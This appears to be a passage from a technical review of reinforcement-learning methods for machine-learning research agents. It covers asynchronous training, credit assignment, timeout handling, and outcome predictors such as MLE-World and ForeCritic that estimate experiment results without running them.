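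Small checks seem better at predicting whether a large run will finish than how good the resulting model will be. At LinkedIn, generated code first has to pass tests on one GPU with a sample of the data, including a run of 30 training steps in which the loss must fall. Ray and colleagues report that 92 of 115 attempts went on to complete training at full scale, but 15 of those 92 models missed their quality target.

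None of this shows whether an agent's skills transfer to larger experiments, since a researcher who has worked only with small models might still adapt well to large ones. Falck and colleagues tested this by giving Faraday and Claude Opus 4.8 enough compute to repeat one experiment from each of eight new papers at full size. This meant up to eight hours on eight B300s, which are newer and faster than the H200. Faraday had trained with at most an hour on a seventh of a GPU, yet it scored higher on average and on five of the eight papers.

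That is encouraging but weak evidence. Each agent made one attempt per paper, and if the two agents were equally good, Faraday would still get five or more wins 36% of the time. Falck and colleagues had not checked their AI judge against human ratings for experiments of this size. They also didn't run the untrained version of Faraday, so we can't tell from this test how much of its performance came from what it learned on small experiments and how much from what the original model and its coding tool could already do.

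A builder could reward transfer more directly by letting the agent experiment at several small model sizes and then grading its chosen method at a larger one. This would give the agent a reason to prefer methods whose advantage lasts as models grow. The larger run would happen only once per rollout, so ten five-minute experiments and a final one-hour run, all on one GPU, would use less than two GPU-hours.

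## Training on attempts that last for hours

Even a developer who can pay for every GPU-hour has to wait for long rollouts to finish. An update needs finished rollouts, and the next rollouts need the updated model. If every update waits for its own batch, training takes at least

$$T = U \times D$$

where $U$ is the number of updates and $D$ is how long the slowest rollout in a batch takes. With 300 updates and six-hour rollouts, that is 1,800 hours, or 75 days. More GPUs allow more rollouts side by side, but they don't shorten the 75 days, because nobody can start a rollout with a model that doesn't exist yet.

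At the 12-hour limit of MLE-Dojo and MLExpert, the same 300 updates could take 150 days. Faraday's 659 updates, with limits of 30 minutes and then an hour, could have taken 19.5 days if each had waited for a rollout that used its full time. Shortening the experiment reduces $D$ directly. A developer could also make fewer, larger updates. At six hours each, a hundred updates of triple the size would take 25 days, but the extra data would mostly make each step more accurate, and the model would take only a third as many steps.

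### Overlapping updates with rollouts

Asynchronous training reduces waiting. One set of GPUs generates rollouts continuously, and another computes updates from the finished ones. A rollout that began with version 10 of the model may finish when the trainer has reached version 15. Its staleness, the number of model updates since the rollout began, is 5.

Suppose that the developer accepts rollouts up to $\alpha$ updates old. Then $\alpha + 1$ batches can be in progress at once with staggered starts, and an update can happen every $D/(\alpha+1)$ hours. For six-hour rollouts, ignoring the time to compute the updates, this gives:

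| Staleness limit | Batches in progress | Hours between updates | Time for 300 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6 | 75 days |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 37.5 days |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 25 days |
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 12.5 days |

The total number of rollouts and therefore the GPU-hours stay the same, but finishing in a sixth of the time takes six times as many GPUs at once.

The disadvantage is that an old rollout shows what worked for an older model. The usual correction multiplies each token's contribution to the update by the probability the current model gives the token divided by the probability the older model gave it. The algorithm also limits how far this ratio can move from 1.

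Corrections of this kind need care with long rollouts, because the ratio for a whole rollout is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If a model wrote 90,000 tokens and its successor makes each one 0.01% more likely, the product is about 8,000. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained coding agents whose rollouts grew to roughly that length. Its update rule uses the geometric mean of the token ratios, which in this example is 1.0001.

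### Waiting for the slowest rollout

So far every rollout has taken six hours, but real rollouts vary in length, and a synchronous update has to wait for the slowest one. Du and colleagues timed 3,699 attempts at software tasks. The average was 15 minutes, but the slowest 1% took more than 53. Each of their updates used around 510 rollouts, so a synchronous update would almost always include one from that slowest 1% and wait at least three and a half times the average. In a separate job that did run in synchronous batches, they found 31 stalls between batches. The median stall lasted 38.7 minutes, and the longest lasted well over two hours.

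Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part II*, a report on Alibaba's training system ROLL Flash, derive upper bounds on the time per update. With $N$ rollouts per update and $K$ workers that handle one rollout at a time, the synchronous bound is

$$\frac{N}{K}\left(\mu_{gen} + E\,\mu_{train}\right) + L_{gen}$$

Here $\mu_{gen}$ is the average time to generate a rollout, $\mu_{train}$ is the average time to train on it once, $E$ is the number of times training uses each rollout, and $L_{gen}$ is the time to generate the longest rollout. With asynchronous training and the best split of workers between generation and training, only the last term changes, becoming $L_{gen}/(\alpha+1)$.

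More workers shrink the first term but leave the second as it is. Take 512 rollouts that average 90 minutes, with a longest of six hours, and ignore training time:

| Workers | Synchronous bound | Bound with a staleness limit of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 12 hours | 8 hours |
| 256 | 9 hours | 5 hours |
| 512 | 7.5 hours | 3.5 hours |

(These are worst cases. With 512 workers, every rollout starts at once, so the actual synchronous wait is six hours.) Quadrupling the number of workers saves less than half of the synchronous time, because the longest rollout takes up most of the remaining time.

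In *PEARL*, Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured the same effect on software tasks. Increasing the GPUs for rollouts by 50%, from 16 to 24, cut rollout time by only 10.3%. They estimate that even with unlimited GPUs, a batch of rollouts would take 216 seconds and the update 164, so the trainer would still spend about a quarter of its time waiting. Part of the reason is specific to language models. A GPU has to read all of the model's weights to generate each next token, whether it is running one rollout or thirty, so spreading the rollouts across more GPUs wastes much of that work.

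### What asynchronous training saves in practice

On software tasks, Lu and colleagues cut a training run from 10.22 hours to 5.65 with the same number of GPUs. They first let the GPUs generate text for one rollout while another waited for its environment, which cut the time to 8.32 hours. Asynchronous updates with a staleness limit of 1 cut it to 6.09. Finally, they started 153 rollouts when the update needed only 128, so that a few slow or broken environments couldn't delay it, and this brought the time to 5.65 hours. The overall speedup was 1.81 times, compared with 2.72 times on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and up to 2.24 times on mathematics problems.

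Du and colleagues compared synchronous and asynchronous training directly. In 7.5 hours, the synchronous run completed three updates and the asynchronous run completed seven. The synchronous run had slower GPUs for computing updates. After correcting for this, they found that an update took 1.9 hours in synchronous training and 1.0 hours in asynchronous training, which is close to the halving that a staleness limit of 1 allows. The asynchronous trainer still spent 41% of its time waiting for rollouts with one agent program and 66% with another.

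PEARL uses some of this idle time by running rollouts on the training GPUs between updates. It also uses spare GPUs when a cluster has them, and sets whether the same GPUs both read new text and generate replies. Its throughput was 2.17 to 2.79 times that of a version of ROLL with four GPUs for rollouts, but much of that gain comes from extra hardware, since PEARL had up to twelve more GPUs. Compared with a rival system that had access to the same GPUs, its throughput was about 6% to 36% higher.

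### Pausing a rollout and finishing it later

A system can also update the model before every rollout has finished and keep the unfinished ones for later. *APRIL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts more rollouts than an update needs, for example 512 when it needs 256. Once 256 have finished, the system pauses the others, saves their text and updates the model. The updated model continues the saved rollouts before starting new ones, so a single rollout may contain text from different versions of the model.

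On mathematics problems, partial rollouts increased throughput by 22.5% on average, with larger gains for GRPO (over 30%) than for DAPO (about 10%). Roughly 40% of the tokens in a typical step came from earlier versions of the model, though no rollout involved more than five. The models trained this way were also 2.1 percentage points more accurate on average, but most of that difference came from two of the twelve comparisons. The other ten average about 0.4 points, so it is safer to conclude only that partial rollouts did not reduce accuracy.

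To pause a research rollout, the developer has to save the container's files and any half-finished training run as well as the text. But a running experiment doesn't depend on which version of the model started it, so the developer could replace the model during a two-hour experiment without interrupting anything, and the new version could read the results.

### Whether these results apply to research tasks

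All of these measurements come from mathematics, software or text games, where rollouts take minutes. In a research rollout, most of the delay may come from running experiments, in which case PEARL's faster text generation would help less.

The benefit of asynchronous training also depends on how much the rollouts vary in duration. Lu and colleagues simulated environments with an average delay of 10 seconds. Not waiting for slow environments made a step 2.46 times as fast when the standard deviation was also 10 seconds, but only 1.16 times as fast when it was 1 second. If every rollout in a batch runs the same number of fixed five-minute experiments, as in Karpathy's task, few rollouts finish much later than the rest. Overlapping the batches would still raise the number of updates per day.

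The amount of staleness matters more for research. Lu and colleagues found that a limit of 2 usually gave all the speed they could get, because the longest rollout no longer delayed training. With six-hour rollouts and plenty of GPUs, the longest rollout would still delay training at that limit, so a developer would want a limit of 5 or more. In their tests on mathematics, a limit of 8 gave about the same accuracy as synchronous training. That is a good sign, but those rollouts were single answers to a problem. A research agent makes many decisions that depend on each other, and small differences between model versions could lead it to quite different experiments.

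### Why training may favor fast actions

Asynchronous training can also change what the model learns to do. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, consider an agent that can choose between actions of different lengths, such as a script that fits a simple model in a minute and one that trains a neural network for an hour. In a period $T$, they estimate that the system collects

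$$n_x \approx \frac{\pi(x)\,T}{\Delta t_x}$$

results of action $x$, where $\pi(x)$ is the probability that the model chooses it and $\Delta t_x$ is its duration. If the model is equally likely to choose either script, the one-minute script yields 60 times as many results. Each result pushes the model by an amount that depends on its advantage $\hat{A}_x$, so the total push is

$$G_x = \frac{\pi(x)\,T}{\Delta t_x}\,\nabla \log \pi(x)\,\hat{A}_x$$

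where $\nabla \log \pi(x)$ is the change in the weights that makes $x$ more likely. Their remedy is to multiply each result's push by its duration. The $\Delta t_x$ then cancels, and the hour-long script has as much influence as its probability and advantage warrant. (They also divide by the average duration in the batch, to stop the updates from becoming huge.)

The factor of 60 is right if, at any given time, half the workers are running the fast script and half the slow one. If each worker instead picks a script at random each time it finishes one, it will complete equal numbers of both in the long run, but spend 60 of every 61 minutes on the slow one. Weighting by duration would then give the slow script 60 times too much influence.

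Training can still be biased towards speed in that case. Yang and colleagues point out that slow scripts run into time limits more often. Fast scripts also return their results sooner, so after half an hour every finished result comes from the one-minute script, and the model may have changed a good deal before the first neural network finishes training. A system that starts more rollouts than it needs and keeps the first to finish has a similar bias, unless it resumes the others as APRIL does.

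Yang and colleagues saw this happen on a text-classification task. Without the weighting, the model settled on logistic regression, which ran in under a second and scored 0.64. With it, the model also explored slower methods such as gradient boosting, which scored higher. Average running times still fell during training, so the weighting reduced the preference for speed but probably didn't remove it. Tian and Yang's time penalty, by contrast, is meant to encourage fast scripts.

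### A small model trained on one task at a time

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-3B, a model with only 3 billion parameters, on 12 Kaggle tasks from MLE-bench. Yang and colleagues chose tasks on which the untrained model could produce at least one valid solution in 128 tries, because training needed some valid solutions to start from. The model wrote a whole solution at once in at most 1,024 tokens, and half the time it was given an earlier solution to improve. The reward was the test score. When a script failed, the model could still earn partial credit based on print statements inserted in the code. Training took one to three days per task on eight A100s (older Nvidia data-centre GPUs), or 192 to 576 GPU-hours.

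For comparison they used much larger models in the AIDE scaffold, with 24 or 100 hours per task. They report that the small model got the best final score on 8 of the 12 tasks and beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 22% on average. (The scores they print support 7, because Llama 3.1 405B did better on one of the tabular tasks.)

This is impressive for such a small model, but it doesn't show that the model became a better machine learning engineer. Yang and colleagues trained a separate copy on each task and tested it on that same task. They took the best of 128 samples according to the test score, which had also been the training reward. The training was in effect a long search for one good script, and the weights stored what the search found. That may be a sensible way to spend three days on an important problem, but an agent for new problems needs training that carries over to them, which Yang and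 colleagues left for later work.

### Turning each step into a starting point

Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AceGRPO*, avoid long rollouts during training by having the model practise one step at a time:

1. The system picks eight starting points from a buffer. A starting point contains a task, the current code and the record of earlier attempts.
2. The model writes eight possible next scripts for each one.
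3. The system runs all 64 scripts and scores them by their rank on the Kaggle leaderboard.
4. GRPO compares the eight scripts that share a starting point and updates the model.
5. Every result goes back into the buffer as a new starting point. A script that crashed becomes a debugging task, and one that worked becomes an improvement task.

An update now waits for one execution instead of a whole rollout. If a six-hour rollout consists of twelve half-hour steps, the minimum time for 300 updates falls from 75 days to just over six. Staleness also matters less, because the current model writes the step that the update rewards, even though an older model may have written the code it starts from.

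The buffer soon contains many starting points that are too easy or too hard. The system therefore estimates how much each could teach the model, from the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the eight rewards when it last used that starting point:

$$P = \sigma \times (1 - \mu)$$

(The full formula also caps both factors at 1.) For example:

| Rewards of the eight scripts | $\mu$ | $\sigma$ | $P$ |
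|---|---|---|---|
| All 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four at 0, four at 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| Four at 0.7, four at 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| All 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

Once the buffer is full, the system is about 11 times as likely to choose the starting point in the second row as one with $P = 0$. An untried starting point gets a default of 0.1, and one that the system has just used gets a temporary reduction, so that the system doesn't keep choosing the same few.

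Cai and colleagues trained a model with 30 billion parameters on 134 MLE-Dojo tasks and tested it on 22 MLE-bench competitions that it hadn't trained on:

| Training | Medal rate |
|---|---|
| None | 27.3% |
| Plain GRPO | 34.8% |
| Imitation of successful steps | 36.4% |
| AceGRPO, choosing starting points at random | 42.7% |
| AceGRPO without the growing buffer | 45.5% |
| Full AceGRPO | 51.5% |

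The gain over the untrained model is large, but the smaller differences are less certain because the full system's result had a standard deviation of 8.6 points over three evaluations. The method is also sensitive to the reward. In the main run, part of the reward depended on how much a script improved on its starting point. Without that part, the medal rate after 200 updates was 19.7%, lower than the untrained model's.

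Training took two days, with 16 H200s for the model and 80 consumer GPUs for the scripts. The paper reports 400 updates in the text and 520 in a table, or an average of about six or seven minutes per update. If each of 400 updates had waited for a 12-hour rollout, the limit in the test, training would have taken 200 days.

Training on single steps risks rewarding only immediate improvements. A researcher may spend an afternoon building a better validation set, or run an experiment only to find out why something failed. Neither raises the score at that step, so AceGRPO would give the agent little reason to do it. Still, the trained model kept winning more medals throughout the 12-hour test, while the untrained one mostly stopped improving after six hours. So practice on single steps helps over longer periods, at least on Kaggle problems, where steady small improvements help a lot. The paper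 includes no comparison with GRPO on complete rollouts, presumably because that would have been far too slow.

### Giving credit to one step among hundreds

Training on complete rollouts can reward a step whose benefit comes later, but GRPO still applies the same final score to every step. This becomes a bigger problem when a rollout has hundreds of steps.

A simple model shows roughly how the compute needed grows with the length of an attempt. Suppose that $H$ steps each add an independent random amount, with the same variance, to the final score. The noise from the other steps then grows with $\sqrt{H}$, so the number of rollouts needed to measure one step's effect to a given precision is proportional to $H$. Going from 20 steps to 200 would require ten times as many rollouts, each ten times as long, or a hundred times as much compute. Real steps are neither independent nor equally important,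 but the compute needed still grows with length in roughly this way.

When Du and colleagues trained coding agents with a single final reward, some behaviors improved much more than others. As one agent's rollouts grew from 47 to 83 turns, the share in which it reread a file after changing it rose from 74% to 98%. Its recovery from errors hardly improved. Among rollouts with a failed command, the share that ended in success rose only from 63.9% to 66.8%. Recovery may be harder to learn from one pass-or-fail score because each error needs a different response, whereas an agent can reread files in every rollout. Du and colleagues list the lack of credit for intermediate steps as a limitation, but their data don't show that it caused this difference.

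A critic, a second model that estimates the final score at any point in a rollout, can provide such credit. If its estimate rises from 0.4 to 0.6 after the agent finds a bug in the data, that step gets credit of about 0.2, whatever happens later. Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, use a critic with PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO. They calculate one advantage for each complete response, because estimates for single tokens are noisy, but they limit the probability ratio token by token. With a critic, rollouts also don't have to wait for the rest of a group, which suits asynchronous training. However, the critic has to learn to predict research outcomes, and long rollouts provide few examples.

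AceGRPO assigns precise credit more directly. Its eight scripts start from the same point, so a difference in reward must come from that step or from chance. The two approaches could be combined by having a critic judge how promising the code and notes are after each step, which would give the agent credit for preparation that hasn't yet raised the score. Neither paper tests that combination.

### When a rollout no longer fits in the context window

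A long rollout can exceed the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Many agent programs then replace the older part of the session with a summary. Luo and colleagues instead let the agent keep notes in ordinary files. Before the program clears the context, the agent must write a short file describing its progress. It can also create other files and read them later.

Training a model with 4 billion parameters on four kinds of task, including building machine learning models, raised its success rate on those tasks from 10.2% to 38.3%. A model trained to write summaries reached 24.2%. The improvement on real competitions was much smaller, from no medals to one in 22.

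The notes evidently helped. When Luo and colleagues blanked the saved files the first time the program cleared the context, average success across the four kinds of task fell by 14.1 points. They also trained a version in which the actions that wrote or read notes had no effect on the update. It averaged 21.1% instead of 54.4%, hardly better than the untrained model's 17.4%. A note helps only much later, if at all, so here too credit has to reach an early step.

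Clearing the context also complicates training. The trainer needs the exact text that was in the model's context at each step to compute the probability ratios, but the agent program may have shortened or reformatted that text since. Du and colleagues record the tokens as the model generates them and leave out any part of a rollout that they can't match to its original context.

### Rollouts that run out of time

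Some long rollouts never finish, and the developer has to decide whether the model should learn from them. Du and colleagues mask a rollout that exceeds its time limit or whose environment fails to start, so it stays in the batch but doesn't affect the update. This applied to 2.4% to 7.1% of rollouts, depending on the agent program. They don't mask a rollout that reaches its limit on turns or tokens, because they attribute that to the agent's own behavior.

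The distinction is harder to make in research, where a timeout may be the agent's fault because it started too large an experiment. Suppose a cautious plan always finishes and scores 0.5, while an ambitious one scores 0.8 when it finishes but runs out of time in half its attempts. If timeouts count as zero, the ambitious plan averages 0.4 and training favors the cautious one. If the developer masks them, the ambitious plan appears to average 0.8, and the agent learns to start experiments it often can't finish.

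Masking is better when the machine was slow or the environment broke, and counting the failure is better when the agent could have known how long the experiment would take. To tell these cases apart, a developer needs a record of how much time went to the agent's own code and how much to queues, loading data and starting containers. Grading whatever exists at the deadline, as Falck and colleagues do, avoids some of this difficulty.

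## Recorded and predicted results in place of live experiments

Smaller experiments and better scheduling reduce the resources that live runs need, but the agent still has to run an experiment for each result. A developer can avoid some live runs by recording results in advance or using a model to predict them.

### Lookup tables

Researchers have already used recorded results in neural architecture search, where an algorithm looks for the best design for a neural network. The algorithm normally has to train a design to find out how good it is, and some early searches took months of compute. For *NAS-Bench-101*, Ying, Klein and colleagues (2019) trained every design that a set of rules allows, about 423,000 small image-recognition networks, on CIFAR-10. A search algorithm can now look up a network's accuracy and training time instead of training it.

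The table in *NAS-Bench-101* took more than 100 TPU-years to build (a TPU is an AI chip made by Google), or about two hours per network. Looking up a result takes almost no compute. According to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), the table also has results for three random seeds per network, so a researcher can check whether the difference between two designs is larger than the variation between seeds.

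This works only when the list of designs is fairly short. A later benchmark, NAS-Bench-301, covers 10<sup>18</sup> designs, according to *Efficient Deep Learning Infrastructures for Embedded Computing Systems* (2024). At two TPU-hours each, training them all would take more than 200 trillion TPU-years. NAS-Bench-301 therefore comes with a surrogate, a model that predicts the result of any of these designs.

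An agent that can write any program does not choose from a fixed list of experiments. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 757,186 runs of programs that agents wrote for Kaggle tasks. About 600,000 remained after they merged programs that differed only in comments or spacing, so an exact lookup could have supplied results for only about a fifth of the queries.

They also tried a looser lookup, which copies the result of the most similar recorded program for the same task. It gave the right terminal output (the text a program prints, including any error message) for only 28% of new programs, because changing one line can cause a different error. Its validation scores were within 5% of the real ones for 56% of programs, but always predicting the task's typical score did about as well.

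### Asking a language model which program will score higher

An outcome predictor estimates an experiment's result without running it, and the simplest kind needs no training. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents ForeAgent, an agent that asks an ordinary language model which of two programs would get the better test score. The model reads the task description, both programs and a report about the data. For the report, GPT-5.1 writes a script that measures properties of the data, such as the number of examples in each category. A person checks that the script ran properly, and GPT-5.1 then turns the output into advice, for instance that accuracy is a poor measure because only 8.5% of the examples are positive.

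Zheng and colleagues tested whether language models can pick the better of two programs without running them, using 18,438 pairs made from 895 programs for 26 MLE-bench tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 was right 61.5% of the time and GPT-5.1 58.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers varied the input, accuracy was 56.7% without the data report and 61.3% with it. A report about the wrong dataset was hardly better than none, so the model used the facts in the report.

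When agents run programs live, they normally judge each one by its validation score, which the program computes on part of the training data. The program with the better validation score also has the better test score in only 72.2% of the pairs, so DeepSeek's accuracy was about halfway between guessing and a live run.

To improve a program, ForeAgent writes ten candidates and uses a language model to compare them in pairs. It relies on a comparison only if the model's stated confidence is at least 0.7, and then runs the top candidate. On five tasks with a 12-hour limit, it converged about six times as fast as AIDE, tried 3.2 times as many programs, and had a final score about 6% better, measured by the share of human competitors it beat. Two of the five tasks were outside the original 26, but this is a weak test of transfer because the language model hadn't trained on results from the other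 tasks either.

More recent models seem to be better at this. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) gave five of them a working program, its score and a proposed change, and asked them to predict the new score. Claude Opus 5.5 got the direction of the score change right for 82% of 269 proposals, and Kimi K3, the weakest, for 69%. These figures aren't directly comparable with ForeAgent's 61.5%, because half of the proposals came from a prompt to make the score worse, and such changes may be easier to recognise.

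The models were less accurate at predicting the size of a change. Opus 5.5's predictions shared about half their variance with the real changes (R² of 0.49) and were typically about 60% of the real size. Its R² ranged from 0.39 on a task about dog breeds to 0.94 on one about toxic comments. GPT-6 Astra's was 0.81 on one task and 0.02 on another, so a developer would need to check a predictor separately on each kind of task.

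### Predicting everything a program would print

Knowing which program is better doesn't help an agent repair one that crashes. Ko and colleagues trained a model, also called MLE-World, to predict the whole terminal output, so that the agent can read the error message from a run that never happened. The model receives the program, the installed packages with their versions, an overview of the data files and the time limit. It then writes four things in order:

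1. the type of error, or a marker for none
2. the terminal output
3. the validation score
4. whether the program would write a submission file

The predictor is a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, further trained on 497,056 programs for 17 MLE-bench tasks. More than half of those programs had crashed, and another 7% had run out of time. These failures are useful because an agent most needs the predictor when its programs are faulty.

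MLE-World's predicted output matched the real output for 77.9% of 1,700 new programs for the same tasks, compared with 41.1% for a much larger DeepSeek model without this training. Another language model judged two outputs a match if they would lead an agent to the same repair or, for successful runs, if their main scores were within 15% of each other, so an accuracy of 0.85 could match one of 0.95. On a stricter test, MLE-World predicted the validation score within 5% for 78.1% of the programs. It identified every syntax error, which is visible in the code, but matched the output of only 46% of the programs that ran out of time.

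The confidence score is the probability that MLE-World assigns to its first output token, which states the type of error. At each step, the agent writes four candidates and uses the predictions to choose or create one program. It runs that program if the confidence is below 0.50 for a predicted success, or below 0.56 or 0.83 (depending on the search method) for a predicted failure. The threshold is higher for predicted failures because failing programs usually crash within seconds, so checking them takes little time. The agent never runs a program that is predicted to time out, and it always runs one whose predicted score is the best so far.

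The 0.50 threshold has very little effect, since on the held-out programs it would have skipped 99.6% of the running time of predicted successes. The rule about new best scores must therefore trigger nearly all the live runs of programs that MLE-World predicts will work.

Ko and colleagues tried five ways of using the predictions in AIDE, with 12 hours per task and three seeds. In the table, the percentile is the share of human entries that the agent's submission beat:

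| Use of the predictions | Percentile, no thresholds | Hours of live runs | Percentile, with thresholds | Hours of live runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary AIDE) | 45.4 | 9.9 | – | – |
| Choose the best predicted score | 50.2 | 8.9 | 52.9 | 6.0 |
| The same, with a bonus for uncertain programs | 52.1 | 8.9 | 51.1 | 6.2 |
| Compare programs in pairs | 47.1 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 5.1 |
| Combine four programs into one | 47.5 | 7.9 | 52.1 | 4.8 |
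| Revise one program repeatedly | 51.3 | 8.3 | 55.4 | 5.7 |

All five methods beat ordinary AIDE on average, and with thresholds they used 37% to 52% less live running time. The data can't establish which method is best. In the last row, for example, the thresholds added 4.1 points with a standard error of 6.4.

Most of the benefit seems to come from avoiding broken programs. In a separate test of single decisions, picking at random from the candidates that MLE-World predicted would work raised the share of valid submissions from 26.1% to 41.9% and the average percentile by 5.5 points. Ranking those candidates by predicted score added only another 0.7 points. In an earlier set of 8-hour searches, 84% of ordinary AIDE's runs crashed. The agent's language model had only 9 billion parameters, and a stronger one would write fewer broken programs and probably gain less.

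### Predicting only the winner

*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent choosing between programs doesn't need a predicted log. Its model, ForeCritic, reads the same inputs as ForeAgent's language model but outputs only the probability that each program would win.

They trained a model with 9 billion parameters on 5,000 of Zheng and colleagues' pairs, using the real test scores as labels. Training took 33 GPU-hours on Nvidia A800 data-centre chips. Accuracy on 12,438 other pairs rose from 54.5% to 79.4%.

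That is higher than the 72.2% for validation scores, which is surprising for a model that runs nothing. But ForeCritic had learned from test scores on the same 26 tasks, and often from the same programs in other pairs. Lee and colleagues' figures allow a breakdown:

| Programs in the pair | Pairs | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in the training data | 6,442 | 54.9% | 81.5% |
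| One new | 5,495 | 54.6% | 77.7% |
| Both new | 501 | 48.1% | 71.5% |

When both programs are new, ForeCritic is about as accurate as comparing their validation scores, and it typically takes about a second. The untrained model also did worst in the last row, so part of the fall in accuracy is probably due to harder pairs.

Lee and colleagues use a simple model to estimate what better accuracy is worth. Suppose that the candidates' true quality and the predictor's scores follow a bell curve with correlation $\rho$. The predictor's accuracy on pairs is then

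$$p = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\rho$$

An accuracy of 61.5% corresponds to a correlation of 0.35, and 79.4% to 0.80. The best of ten candidates is on average 1.54 standard deviations better than a typical one. Choosing with the weaker predictor would gain 0.54 standard deviations, and choosing with the stronger one would gain 1.23. More candidates hardly make up for the difference, because the weaker predictor would need 907 to do as well as the stronger one does with eight.

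ForeCritic's probabilities are also reliable. When it gave its predicted winner a probability of at least 0.9, which happened for 38% of pairs, it was right 95.2% of the time. In ForeAgent, it eliminates a program only if the other program in the pair has at least a 0.7 probability of winning. In AIDE and in ML-Master, another agent that searches a tree of programs, ForeCritic replaces every live run until the final submission, however uncertain its predictions are.

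Lee and colleagues ran the three agents on ten MLE-Dojo tasks, once per task:

| Agent | Minutes per task, original | Minutes with ForeCritic | Speedup | Mean score, original | Mean score with ForeCritic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 53 | 12 | 4.4× | 0.600 | 0.599 |
| ML-Master | 62 | 8 | 7.5× | 0.616 | 0.609 |
| ForeAgent | 69 | 15 | 4.7× | 0.527 | 0.607 |

The time savings are large, but the score columns are poor evidence that quality did not drop, because they average raw metrics across ten tasks and a lower number is better on three of them. ForeAgent's higher mean could therefore partly reflect larger errors. Averaging leaderboard positions, as Ko and colleagues do, would have avoided this.

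A predictor can save time without being accurate. Another fast model, Jev, was right on only 56% of pairs but also cut AIDE's time to about 12 minutes. With Jev, the mean score fell for all three agents, which suggests that accuracy matters, although that mean is flawed in the same way as before.

In all of these systems, a live run still tests the agent's final program. A bad prediction can waste time or lead the system to discard a good idea, but it can't raise the final score, although it could if the developer used predictions as the training reward.

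### What an imagined run can add

Lee and colleagues also prove a limit on what any prediction can contribute. Suppose that, given the code and the description of the data, program A has a 75% chance of beating program B. Always choosing A is then right 75% of the time, and no other rule based on the same inputs can do better. A model that first imagines both runs has learned nothing new about the real ones. If its imagined logs lead it to choose A only 60% of the time, its accuracy is

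$$0.6 \times 0.75 + 0.4 \times 0.25 = 0.55$$

In general, let $\eta_k$ be the probability that program $k$ wins given the inputs, and $\pi_k$ the probability that the predictor chooses it. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \pi_k\,\eta_k\Big] \le \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_k \eta_k\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all decisions. The sum is a weighted average of the winning probabilities, so it can't exceed the largest of them, however long the model reasons.

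Trying to predict a whole log can even make the decision worse. Lee and colleagues construct an example in which each program prints one useful bit (1 for success, 0 for failure) and then ten bits that have nothing to do with success. The predictor is so simple that it has only one number per program, which it must use as the probability of a 1 for all eleven bits:

| Program | Chance of success | Chance that each other bit is 1 | Number that best fits the whole log |
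|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | (0.8 + 10 × 0.1) / 11 = 0.16 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | (0.3 + 10 × 0.9) / 11 = 0.85 |

The ten irrelevant bits dominate the fit, so the predictor predicts that B will succeed 85% of the time and picks B in every case, although A is much better. If it had learned from the useful bit alone, it would always pick A.

Real logs contain many lines about progress and few about the final score, but a language model can give each token its own probability, so it doesn't face this trade-off in the same way. MLE-World also has a separate field for the score. When Ko and colleagues trained a version without the log, the scores it gave were about as accurate, but it gave one for only 77.0% of the programs that had a score, compared with 89.5% for the full version. Learning to predict the log seems to have helped the full version give a score more often.

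The limit on accuracy applies even to a model that makes the best possible use of its inputs. Real models fall short of that, though writing out intermediate steps may help them get closer. Bansal and colleagues found that Opus 5.5's R² rose from 0.35 at its lowest reasoning setting to 0.49 at its highest. But on the pairs used to test ForeCritic, reasoning improved a general 9-billion-parameter Qwen model by only 0.3 percentage points, while training on real results made a much larger difference.

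This limit no longer holds if the predictor gathers new evidence. In *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026), a language model read earlier programs and their scores, then chose among 15 candidate programs at a time. This raised an agent's average score on 20 research tasks from 0.684 to 0.711, on a scale where 1 is the best published result. When the model could also run small trial experiments before choosing, the score rose to 0.729, even though the trials took up part of the agent's 24 hours. The small trials provided a good part of the benefit of running every candidate in full, which scored 0.748 without counting the time spent on rejected candidates.

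Even a perfect prediction of which program is more likely to win can lead to a poor choice. Lee and colleagues describe one program that always scores 0.60 and another that scores 0.61 with probability 0.51 and otherwise fails completely. The second wins more often, but its average score is only 0.31. ForeCritic would favor the second because it learns only which program wins, not by how much.

### Tasks the predictor has never seen

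The main tests of both trained predictors used tasks from their training data, which is a serious weakness if the aim is to train an agent on a wide range of research. Ko and colleagues also tested MLE-World on 300 programs from three new tasks:

| Field | MLE-World, known tasks | DeepSeek, known tasks | MLE-World, new tasks | DeepSeek, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal output | 77.9% | 41.1% | 53.3% | 42.1% |
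| Type of error | 86.4% | 57.2% | 60.3% | 63.7% |
| Validation score | 78.1% | 18.6% | 44.7% | 21.3% |

The tasks were new to MLE-World, while all of them were equally unfamiliar to DeepSeek. MLE-World's lead over DeepSeek on terminal output shrank from 37 points to 11, and it was slightly worse at predicting the type of error. Its confidence score comes from its error-type prediction, so the thresholds might also work less well on new tasks.

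Even these results may be optimistic. All three new tasks involve images, as do several of the training tasks. Most of the programs failed, so the test mainly measured how well MLE-World recognises common errors. The figure for validation scores has a standard error of 7 points. Ko and colleagues' search experiments used only the 17 training tasks, so the gains in percentile may not carry over to new tasks.

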